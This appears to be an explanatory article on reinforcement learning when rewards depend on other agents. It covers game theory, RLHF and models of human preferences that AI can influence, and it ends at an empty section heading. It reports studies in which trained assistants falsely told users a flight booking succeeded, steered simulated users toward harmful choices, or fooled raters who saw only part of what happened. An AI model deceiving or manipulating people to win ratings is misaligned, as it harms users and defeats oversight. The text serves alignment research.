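# Reward functions that depend on other agents: human feedback, multi-agent training and interactive proofs

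## How rewards work when other agents share the environment

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error which actions to take. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that determines this number from the situation and the action. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the expected total reward. A chess program's policy picks moves, and its reward may be 1 for a win. For a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, the policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and the reward often comes from people's opinions of those responses.

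A chatbot trained on human ratings fits poorly with the textbook account, in which the reward function is a fixed feature of the world. The person rating its answers can misread them or rate them strategically, and the chatbot's own behaviour can make either more likely. The same difficulty arises with opponents in a game and verifiers who check a proof, because the agent's reward depends on what they do. Most of the tools for handling such rewards come from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide.

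### One agent

The standard model of a single agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the theory, define it by five things: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $P$, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1. At each step $t$ the agent sees the state $s_t$ and draws an action $a_t$ from its policy $\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$. It collects its reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. The word "Markov" means that the present state and action settle these probabilities, whatever happened earlier. The agent's task is to find the policy that maximises

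$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The survey also lets the reward depend on the next state; averaging over next states gives this shorter form. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of the same reward now.

In this model, $J$ puts every policy on a single scale, so "the best policy" is well defined. A learner can find it, at least when states and actions are finite. Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state, provably converges to the correct values under certain conditions on its step size. The MDP's $P$ and $R$ also stay fixed while the agent learns, rather than adjusting to its behavior.

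### Several agents

A Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, drops both features. There are now $n$ agents, each with its own actions and its own reward function. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a paper on balancing an AI agent's safety against its autonomy, credits the model to Lloyd Shapley's work of 1953 and writes the reward as a function of the state and of everybody's actions together. Agent $i$ receives

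$$R_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_n),$$

and the next state likewise depends on all $n$ actions. Agent $i$'s expected total is therefore $J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$, where $\pi_i$ is its own policy and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all the others. It controls only the first argument.

Take two drivers who meet on a narrow road. Each can keep left or keep right. If both keep to the same side they pass, and each earns 1; otherwise they collide and earn nothing. The game has a single state and a single step, so a table holds all of it (A's reward first, then B's):

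| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whether keeping left is a good policy for A depends on what B does. If B keeps left with probability $q$, A's average reward is $q$ for keeping left and $1 - q$ for keeping right, so keeping left is better exactly when $q$ exceeds one half. Game theorists call the policy that earns an agent the most reward, given fixed policies of the others, its best response. A driver who has learned to drive well in Britain and still keeps left in France will do badly there, although the reward function is the same in both countries.

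If B's policy in this example never changes, B is just part of the environment, as in the single-agent case. Liu, Sun and Li (2024) make the same point about chatbots in *Large Language Models as Agents in Two-Player Games*. They treat the user and the language model as two players who take turns producing text, and observe that fixing the user's policy turns the game into an ordinary MDP for the model. They then assume a fixed user policy when they interpret the usual stages of language-model training. This assumption is convenient, but whether it is harmless depends on how much users change in response to the model.

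### Common interests and conflicting ones

Games differ in how the agents' rewards relate. In a common-payoff game, all agents share one reward function, as the two drivers do. In a zero-sum game, the rewards always add up to zero, so with two players one side's gain is the other's loss. Chess is the usual example. General-sum games place no restriction on the rewards, so the agents' interests may partly coincide and partly clash. For example, a shop and its customer both gain from a sale but disagree about the price.

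Agents with a common payoff can still fail to coordinate. The drivers want exactly the same thing, but they can still crash. Zhang and colleagues note that single-agent methods carry over to the common-payoff case if all the agents are coordinated as one decision maker. When one of the agents is a person, the whole difficulty is meeting that condition.

Two-player zero-sum games have a clean solution that general-sum games lack. Suppose each player picks the randomised strategy that does best against the opponent's most damaging reply. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that both calculations give the same number, called the value of the game. Player 1 can guarantee herself at least this value, and player 2 can prevent her from getting more. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, remarks that if game theory can be said to truly solve any class of games, it is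 this one, leaving aside games that can be solved by simply eliminating inferior moves.

### Nash equilibrium

Since no policy is best in itself, theorists look for sets of policies that fit together. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies $(\pi_1^*, \dots, \pi_n^*)$ in which each is a best response to the rest. For every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i$,

$$J_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*).$$

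No agent can gain by changing its policy alone. An $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium weakens this a little: no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$.

Such equilibria exist under broad conditions. A. M. Fink proved in 1964 that every discounted stochastic game with $n$ players and finitely many states and actions has at least one equilibrium in stationary strategies, which are policies that depend only on the current state (*Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2020). But an equilibrium may not be unique or give good outcomes. The driving game has three: both drivers keep left, both keep right, or each tosses a coin to choose a side. In the third, the drivers crash half the time on average, but neither can do better by switching because either side earns an expected reward of one half against a driver who tosses a coin.

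An equilibrium need not be good for any of the agents. Straka's (2025) university lecture *Multi-Agent RL, RL from Human Feedback* uses two classic games to show this. In the stag hunt, two hunters who go after a stag together earn 2 each, a hunter who goes after a rabbit earns 1 regardless of what the other does, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone earns 0. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, but so is both hunting rabbits, at half the payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects lose 1 each if both stay silent and 2 each if both testify. Each suspect does better by testifying whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to testify, even though both would lose less if both stayed silent.

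### Moving first

Nash equilibrium treats the agents as if they chose at the same time. Often they do not. In a Stackelberg game one player, the leader, commits to a policy, and the other, the follower, sees the commitment and responds. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, write the solution in two lines, which in the notation used above become

$$\pi_2^*(\pi_1) \in \arg\max_{\pi_2} J_2(\pi_1, \pi_2), \qquad \pi_1^* \in \arg\max_{\pi_1} J_1\big(\pi_1, \pi_2^*(\pi_1)\big).$$

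The follower best-responds to whatever the leader has done. The leader chooses with that response already in the calculation.

Commitment can be worth a good deal. Conitzer illustrates this with a game in which player 1 picks a row and player 2 a column:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

When both players move at once, U gives player 1 more than D whichever column player 2 chooses. Player 2 can predict that she will play U, so he plays L, and each gets 1. If player 1 instead commits to D in advance, player 2's best reply is R, and she gets 2, even though D gives her less than U in every column. She can do better still by committing to choose at random. If she plays U with probability 0.49 and D with probability 0.51, player 2 still prefers R, and her average rises to 2.49. This average approaches 2.5 as the probability of U rises toward 0.5.

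The commitment has to be binding. If player 1 merely announced D, she would have an incentive to switch back to U, player 2 would foresee it, and both would get a payoff of 1 again. Committing first gives no advantage in two-player zero-sum games, because the optimal lottery to commit to is also a Nash strategy. In general-sum games, the order of moves can change the outcome. A developer who releases a trained model to the public is in something like the leader's position, because the model's policy is fixed for a while and users adapt to it.

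### What a designer loses

Someone who trains an agent among others has to settle for an equilibrium instead of the optimum they could seek for a single agent. They must then say which equilibrium, and why the other agents should be expected to play their part in it. Equilibrium may not be the right goal, either. Straka tells his students that it is unclear what the goal of multi-agent learning should be. Zhang and colleagues report a similar complaint from within the field, that Nash equilibrium makes sense for agents who reason perfectly about each other's reasoning, but real agents reason only so far. They describe a more modest alternative, which is to fix a class of other agents that one expects to meet and look for the policy that learns best against those.

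Learning also gets harder because the other agents are usually learning too. From each agent's point of view, the environment keeps changing, but the convergence proofs for single-agent methods assume that it doesn't. For example, two drivers who have just collided may both switch sides and collide again. Whether training settles down is a difficult question about learning dynamics.

In an MDP, lowering the reward for an action can never raise the highest total reward the agent can reach. When other agents share the environment, it can. In the simultaneous-move version of Conitzer's game, suppose a designer deducts 2 from player 1's reward every time she plays U. Row U now gives her −1 or 1, while row D still gives her 0 or 2, so she will play D. If player 2 knows about the deduction, he plays R, and player 1 gets 2 instead of the 1 she got before. She benefits from the deduction because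 player 2 responds to her incentives. People who deal with an AI system can also respond to its incentives. If they believe that the developer rewards it for pleasing them, they may trust it less or put more pressure on it.

### Four places for the human

When the other agent is a person, the modeller has to decide where in the mathematics to put them. The literature uses four places.

A person can be the source of the reward signal. They judge what the agent did, and their judgement, or a prediction of it, serves as $R$. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method for training chatbots on people's judgements, works this way. The person has no moves in the game and no state that the agent could alter, but their judgement can still be wrong. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study an evaluator who sees only part of what happened, and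 show that training then favours policies whose behaviour looks good to the evaluator.

When the person is part of the environment, their beliefs, moods and habits belong to the state $s$, and the transition rule $P$ describes how the agent's actions change them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) includes a test setting of this kind. A simulated user asks for advice and acts on it, and the outcome affects the ratings the user gives later in the conversation.

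The person can be another player, with their own actions and a reward function that may or may not match the system's. Cai and colleagues review work on groups of people who misreport their preferences to pull a model towards their own side, which a person acting only as a source of signals could not do.

Finally, the person can judge arguments about the work instead of inspecting it directly. One AI system, or two on opposite sides, presents the arguments, and the person's verdict determines each system's reward. The judge's role resembles the rater's, except that the other side's questions or objections may bring out facts the judge could not have found alone.

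These categories are modelling choices, and the same user pressing a thumbs-up button could appear in any of the first three. The categories also overlap. Lang and colleagues point out that RLHF can be read as a special case of assistance problems, in which the human is a player whose actions reveal the goal.

### A failed booking

A small example shows the differences. A user asks a chatbot to book a flight. The chatbot calls a booking tool, which returns an error. The user sees only the chatbot's message, not the log of tool calls, and rates that message immediately. The chatbot can report the failure or claim that the booking went through.

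| Message | User's rating | Worth to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report of the failure | 2 | 2 |
| False claim of success | 5 | −10 |

The honest message disappoints the user but leaves them time to book elsewhere, while the false one pleases them only until they arrive at the airport without a seat.

The numbers are invented, but the situation comes from Williams and colleagues, who trained a language model in this setting on ratings from simulated users. The simulated users tended to give the assistant lower ratings when it mentioned the error, and the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, or carried on as though it had never called the tool. A second language model played the users, so the result is evidence of how such ratings affect training, but not of how often real travellers would give them. The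 simulated users' blind spot is realistic enough, though, because hardly anyone who books through a chatbot reads the tool's error messages.

Suppose the chatbot lies with probability $p$. Its average rating is $2 + 3p$, and its average worth to the user is $2 - 12p$. Training on ratings pushes $p$ towards 1. When $p$ reaches one sixth, the average rating has risen from 2 to 2.5, which would look like modest progress to a developer, but the chatbot is already worth nothing to the user.

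Researchers disagree about how to describe what went wrong. If ratings measure a fixed reward, the 5 is a bad measurement. If the user is part of the environment, the chatbot earned the 5 by changing what the user believes. If the user is a partner whose goal the chatbot must work out, the 5 is evidence about that goal, and its meaning depends on what the user could see. A judge might not have given the 5 if a second system had pointed to the log.

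## Human feedback as a measurement of a fixed reward

Standard RLHF is based on the view that each person has a reward function that stays the same while they answer questions about it, and that every rating or choice is a noisy measurement of that function. On this view, a rating can be mistaken because there is a function it should have matched. Once developers have learned the function from enough measurements, the problem no longer involves the people, only a single agent with a fixed reward.

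*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) writes the usual model of feedback as $y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, \varepsilon_i)$. Here $\mathcal{H}$ is a person whose wishes fit some reward function $r_{\mathcal{H}}$, $x_i$ is a sample of the system's output, $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise and $y_i$ is the feedback. The paper traces the idea to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers people's goals from their choices.

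### From comparisons to a policy

Developers start with a language model trained on a large body of text and on examples of good answers. This model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, generates two responses to a prompt $x$, and a person picks the better one. Developers usually ask for a choice rather than scores because people find it hard to score responses consistently.

A statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the choices into numbers. If responses A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

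$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

When the rewards are equal, people choose A half the time. When A's reward is higher by 1, they choose it 73% of the time, and when it is higher by 2, they choose it 88% of the time. This noise is useful because we can estimate the size of the gap from the share of people who disagree. If everyone chose A, the best-fitting gap would be infinite.

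The reward model $r_\phi$ is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\phi$. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, appears in Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*. With $y_i^w$ for the response the person chose and $y_i^l$ for the other, it is

$$L(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i, y_i^w) - r_\phi(x_i, y_i^l)\big).$$

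A comparison adds 0.31 to the total loss if the network scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. If 73 out of 100 people prefer A to B, the loss for that pair is lowest when A scores about 1 point higher than B, because the predicted share of people who prefer A then matches the actual share.

Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on the reward model's scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

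$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Casper and colleagues report that language models trained without the KL penalty often learn to produce nonsense that the reward model scores highly.

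This objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r$ and putting the result into $J$ gives $J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its exponentiated reward.

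Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 0.5$. The weights are $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and 1, so the trained policy picks the better response 88% of the time. Always picking it would raise the average reward from 0.88 to 1, but the penalty would rise from 0.16 to 0.35.

In a small experiment by Xu and colleagues, no setting of the penalty made a model's answers match the preferences of a simulated population. The model had two possible responses to a single prompt and began by giving the first one 77% of the time, while only two thirds of the population favoured it. Reinforcement learning pushed this share towards 100%. A stronger penalty kept it near 77% but never brought it down to two thirds because, under the formula, any reward gap in favour of a response raises its odds above the reference policy's. A developer who wants answers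 to vary as people's tastes do therefore needs another objective. Xu and colleagues propose one that fits the model's response probabilities directly to the comparisons.

### The case for a fixed reward

The approach splits a difficult problem into two familiar ones, learning a reward model and training a policy with it. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers can train the reward model with ordinary supervised learning and test it before any policy depends on it. The reward model can then score responses that nobody has rated, so the policy can train without people present.

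Human judgements are also expensive, so it is valuable to reuse them. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's RLHF course puts a typical multi-batch contract for human data at about $500,000, and much of the first batches goes to waste. If people's reward functions don't change, the usable comparisons can also train next year's reward model.

Optimisation is also more stable, because the reward function does not change while the policy trains and the objective has exactly one best policy. That policy is unique because the average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and the KL penalty is strictly convex. Training a real network can still go wrong, but not because another player is adapting to it.

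The strongest point in the view's favour may be that, if there is a fact about what people want, a wrong reward is a measurement error, which developers know how to reduce. They can collect more labels, give raters more time, or write clearer instructions. Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into those that better methods could address within RLHF and those that need a different approach. Careless mistakes, unrepresentative raters and raters who see too little are all in the first group.

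Lambert doubts that the reward being measured exists. The usual justification for representing preferences with a single number is von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem, which shows that a person whose preferences obey a few axioms chooses as if maximising the average of some utility function. Lambert argues that hardly any of these axioms hold in RLHF. Preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular. But a measurement can be useful without a perfect theory behind it, as exam marks are, and a reward model that predicts most choices may be good enough to improve a chatbot.

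Comparisons can mislead even when people answer honestly and nothing drifts, which is a harder problem for this defence. Casper and colleagues imagine two types of response. A rater always values type A at 1, but values type B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, when the rater overlooks what is good about it. The rater therefore prefers A in 60% of comparisons, and Bradley–Terry scores A 0.41 higher than B, although the rater values B at 4 on average and A at only 1. More comparisons of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the ranking.

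### Feedback that depends on the learner

Before chatbots, researchers had people train robots and game characters by praising or scolding them as they acted. Treating the praise as an ordinary reward often failed, because agents found loops that let them collect it repeatedly. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's system, TAMER, instead learns to predict the feedback for each action in each situation and picks the action with the highest prediction, without considering later feedback. It still assumes that the same action in the same situation will earn the same feedback, regardless of how the learner usually behaves.

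MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested that assumption with a virtual dog. Online participants had to teach it to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and programmed its first two walks to match. On the third walk, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoids the green squares but is longer than necessary. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise).

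Everyone saw the same first step in the third walk. Its mean score was 9.8 when the dog had previously been bad, −18.3 when it had been alright and −10.8 when it had been good. Only the scores for the bad dog differed reliably from the others, but that difference is enough to refute the assumption that feedback measures a fixed reward, because people rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise.

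MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the advantage function,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ and then following policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total from following $\pi$ throughout. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 1 and 2. If the learner always takes the worst, the middle action has an advantage of 1, and a trainer should praise it. Once the learner always takes the best, the same action has an advantage of −1.

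Their algorithm, COACH, uses the person's feedback $f$ in place of the advantage estimate in a policy-gradient method. Such methods nudge a policy towards actions that did better than expected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) gives the update direction as $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, f]$, where $\theta$ is the policy's parameters. Positive feedback makes an action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. If the feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a local optimum, and *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) contains a similar proof for a variant. But a real trainer can only guess at the learner's policy from its behaviour.

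The dog study is stronger evidence against fixed feedback than for the advantage function. When an alright dog repeats its usual step, the advantage is zero, but participants gave that step clearly negative scores. They may have been punishing the lack of progress.

MacGlashan and colleagues also trained a wheeled robot with both systems. COACH learned all five behaviours they tried, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed on the two that combined earlier lessons. In one test, they praised the robot many times in quick succession for staying still, and then praised it once more. TAMER treated the single reward as a lower measurement of the value of staying, and the robot drove off. This failure is evidence against the measurement view, but the evidence is weak because one co-author did all the training, using the strategies that COACH was built to exploit.

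Chatbot developers mostly collect comparisons, which partly protects them from changes in raters' standards. If a rater's standards rise as the chatbot improves, the scores of both responses fall by the same amount and the difference between them is unchanged. Similarly, $V^\pi(s)$ cancels when the advantage of one action is subtracted from that of another in the same state. Comparisons don't remove the effect of a change that lowers one response's score more than the other's, as can happen when a rater has grown tired of flattery. They also don't help with thumbs-up votes, which people give to one response at a time.

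### A reward model that moves with the policy

The reward model has to be updated even if people never change, because it is accurate only for the sorts of responses that raters have compared, and training pushes the policy towards other sorts. Developers therefore repeat the pipeline, which is called iterated RLHF. In each round, the new policy generates responses, people compare them, and developers retrain the reward model on the comparisons and then train the policy again. Casper and colleagues warn that running rounds too often wastes information in the labels, while running them too rarely lets the policy drift to responses where the reward model is unreliable.

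Each repetition also skews the next batch of data toward response styles that the reward model overrates, while styles it underrates disappear. Once the policy stops producing an underrated style, raters never see it and cannot correct its score.

Since each network now shapes the other's training, some researchers treat the loop as a Stackelberg game. In STA-RLHF, which Jacob Makar-Limanov and colleagues presented in 2024, the language model leads and the reward model follows. As Cai and colleagues describe it, the method searches for the equilibrium by nested optimisation, with the follower's problem inside the leader's:

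$$\max_\theta J\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big), \qquad \phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\phi L(\theta, \phi).$$

The loss now depends on $\theta$ because the policy generates the responses that people compare. Other researchers instead make the reward model the leader.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, work out what the leader gains by looking ahead. The chain rule gives

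$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}.$$

Standard training uses only the first term, as if the reward model were fixed. The second term accounts for how current responses will change later scores. If the reward model overrates a response, producing it can prompt a correction that lowers future rewards, so a policy that looks ahead has less incentive to exploit the error. Otherwise, the policy can exploit the reward model's blind spots, and retraining on the results can entrench them. Gauthier and colleagues call this "alignment collapse".

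They tested the correction on a small language model over 500 rounds, with a second model standing in for the human raters and a third judging the results on 817 questions. Excluding ties, a version that got the size of each error from the simulated raters won 63% of its comparisons with standard training. A version that estimated the errors from changes in the reward model, as a developer would have to, won 55%, with ties on 374 questions. In separate simulations with a known true reward, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and using a larger reward model helped standard training considerably.

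Looking ahead can do harm. Gauthier and colleagues note that the second term also favours responses that cause the reward model to overrate them. Correction can only bring the reward model closer to the raters' judgements, including the mistaken ones. Both players in this game are networks, and the human raters are still a fixed source of labels.

### A fuller model of feedback

Casper and colleagues think that the simple formula $y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, \varepsilon_i)$ misdescribes the people as well. Their replacement starts by drawing the people from a population, $\Delta\mathcal{H}$. One person (or group) helps to produce the sample, perhaps by chatting with the model, and another gives the feedback:

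$$x_i \sim s(\pi_\theta, \mathcal{H}^{\text{sample}}, c^{\text{sample}}), \qquad y_i = f\big(v(\pi_\theta, x_i), \mathcal{H}^{\text{feedback}}, c^{\text{feedback}}\big).$$

The two $c$ terms stand for the context in which each person acts, such as the time of day or what they have just read. The function $v$ stands for what the rater sees. Casper and colleagues mention researchers who used people's feedback on flat images to try to train a robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and the object instead of reaching for it, because the raters could not tell the difference.

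The fuller formula no longer contains $r_{\mathcal{H}}$. It treats feedback as a particular person's response to a display on a particular occasion, and nothing guarantees that a single reward function explains that response. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar view. It still calls feedback a "measurement", but one that depends on the states of the person, the interface and the agent, including how tired the person is. It adds that a true reward function may not exist for matters of taste.

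Defenders of the fixed reward could reply that developers can correct human feedback for fatigue or a poor display, as physicists correct their readings for temperature. Developers would then need to know how each condition shifts people's answers. Casper and colleagues offer their formula as a guide for future work but give no method for estimating its parts.

### What current practice keeps

Much of the original method is still in use. According to Lambert, almost everyone who trains on preferences still uses pairwise choices and the Bradley–Terry loss, with individual ratings as a supplement. Gauthier and colleagues describe the KL-penalised objective as standard too, though leading developers now retrain the reward model repeatedly instead of measuring the reward once.

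Developers now use human preferences for a narrower range of tasks. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, they can reward correctness directly. Lambert presents preferences as the tool for questions without a right answer, such as which of two poems is better. Software now produces some of the comparisons that people used to make. For an instruction like "respond in all lowercase", it can generate one answer that obeys and another that does not, and label the pair automatically. Lambert says outsiders can't easily check how well the resulting models reflect the instructions given to human raters, because companies keep most of the process private.

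### The booking, read as a bad measurement

In the example of the chatbot that failed to book a flight, this view treats the rating of 5 as a measurement that was off by 15, since the false message was worth −10 to the user. Averaging over more users will not correct the error, because everyone who sees only the message makes the same mistake.

The KL penalty helps only if the reference policy is honest and the penalty is strong. Suppose the reference policy lies after 1% of failed bookings, and training uses the ratings as rewards, 2 for an honest reply and 5 for a lie. With $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies the odds of a lie by $e^3 \approx 20$, and the trained chatbot lies after about 17% of failed bookings. With $\beta = 0.5$, it lies after 80% of them.

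A developer could fix this by improving the measurement, for example by paying reviewers to read the tool's log before rating the message. If their ratings matched the true values of 2 and −10, then at $\beta = 1$ the trained chatbot would lie about fewer than one in ten million failed bookings. This works as long as the reviewers can tell from the log what happened.

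## The human as a part of the environment that the agent can change

Paying reviewers to read the tool's log corrects ratings based on a false message, but it doesn't help when a chatbot changes the user, for instance by making them more trusting or less careful with money. The user's next rating may accurately record what they now think, even though the chatbot caused them to think it. If an evaluator's beliefs, moods and preferences are part of the environment, the agent can also earn reward by changing them, and training strengthens this behaviour whenever it raises reward. In the advice test run by Williams and colleagues, for example, the chatbot learned to steer simulated users towards harmful choices that raised their later ratings.

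### A reward function for each state of mind

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the MDP to cover this case. Their dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, keeps the states $S$ and actions $A$ and adds a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything in the person that affects how they evaluate the AI's actions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the transition rule

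$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

lets the AI's action $a_t$ affect the person's next cognitive state as well as the outside world.

Carroll and colleagues informally define $R_\theta$ as the reward function that the best available reward-learning method would produce if developers applied it to the person in state $\theta$. It therefore reflects the person's tiredness and biases as well as their considered preferences. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is always a "true" reward function underneath, or that anyone could recover one.

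In an ordinary MDP each policy has one score. In a DR-MDP it has one for every cognitive state the person could reach:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where the horizon $H$ is the number of steps that count. If one policy is best on all of these scores, it is the obvious choice. If no policy is, the DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous, and "optimal" has no meaning until someone decides which reward functions count.

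The main example in the paper concerns Bob, who uses an AI system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His rewards are:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural Bob** | 10 | −100 |
| **Influenced Bob** | −100 | 100 |

No policy is best for both natural Bob and influenced Bob, because natural Bob wants the system never to show him such material, even when he would enjoy it, while influenced Bob wants the system to always show it, even when he would object.

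### Pleasing Bob as he is, or as he was

One way to settle the matter is to let Bob judge each step as he is at that step. This is the real-time reward objective:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Doing nothing for all $H$ steps earns a total reward of $10H$. Showing conspiracy theories at every step gives a reward of $-100$ at the first step, before Bob has changed, and $100$ at each later step, for a total of $100H - 200$. With two steps, doing nothing earns 20 and influencing Bob earns 0. With three, doing nothing earns 30 and influencing him earns 100. At any horizon above 2, the optimal policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have an objective close to this one, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

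One obvious fix is to judge every step by Bob's first reward function, $R_{\theta_0}$. Under this initial-reward objective, Bob's later opinions don't affect the AI's reward, and if he starts out natural, the AI leaves him alone. Developers arguably do something similar when they learn a reward model once and then train against it for a long time.

But if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI's best policy is to keep him one. If he drifts back to his natural state by chance, the AI will ignore his objections and influence him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the reward model may not change this, since Bob will ask for more of the same while he is still a conspiracy theorist. They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a man who endorses his own unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns after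 he would otherwise have begun to question them.

Maximising a person's initial reward can even push them away from the preferences it represents. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he became one. An AI that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though each step is worth −10 according to his new preferences. Changing the numbers in the example could make his misery arbitrarily large.

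### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which reward functions count.

| Objective | Who judges each step | Best policy for Bob, who starts natural | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at that step | Influence, if $H > 2$ | Pays for changing people into ones who give more reward |
| Final | The person at the end | Influence, even if $H = 1$ | Ignores all earlier objections |
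| Initial | The person at the start | Do nothing | Lock-in; can push Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Do nothing | Rules out improvement on that path as a goal; still pushes Derek |
| Constrained real-time | The person at that step, with any change to their natural path forbidden | Do nothing | Often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic | The person at that step, with the future ignored | Do nothing | Still permits clickbait; less capable |
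| Privileged | One version of the person chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Someone must make the right choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version, with a veto | Do nothing | Often leaves only inaction |

The final-reward result follows from the scores in a single step. If the agent influences Bob, he scores what just happened at 100; if it does nothing, he scores it at 10. Carroll and colleagues liken this objective to standard RLHF for chatbots, in which people judge a response after reading it, when it may have persuaded them. RLHF also resembles the myopic objective when it scores one response at a time.

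ParetoUD, their own proposal, considers only policies that are "unambiguously desirable", meaning that $EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$ for every reachable $\theta$, where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Of these, it picks one that no other improves on for one $\theta$ without doing worse for another. It allows influence that every version of the person would welcome, so a tutor could still change a pupil. But natural Bob vetoes any conspiracy theory, and in four of their five worked examples the ParetoUD policy never departs from the default action.

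This survey covers only eight candidates, on very small examples, so it does not prove that every other candidate must fail. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of which preferences should take priority. But the examples do show that each of the eight can go wrong even when the designer knows every reward function and exactly how the AI's actions change them, which no real developer does.

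### How far ahead the agent looks

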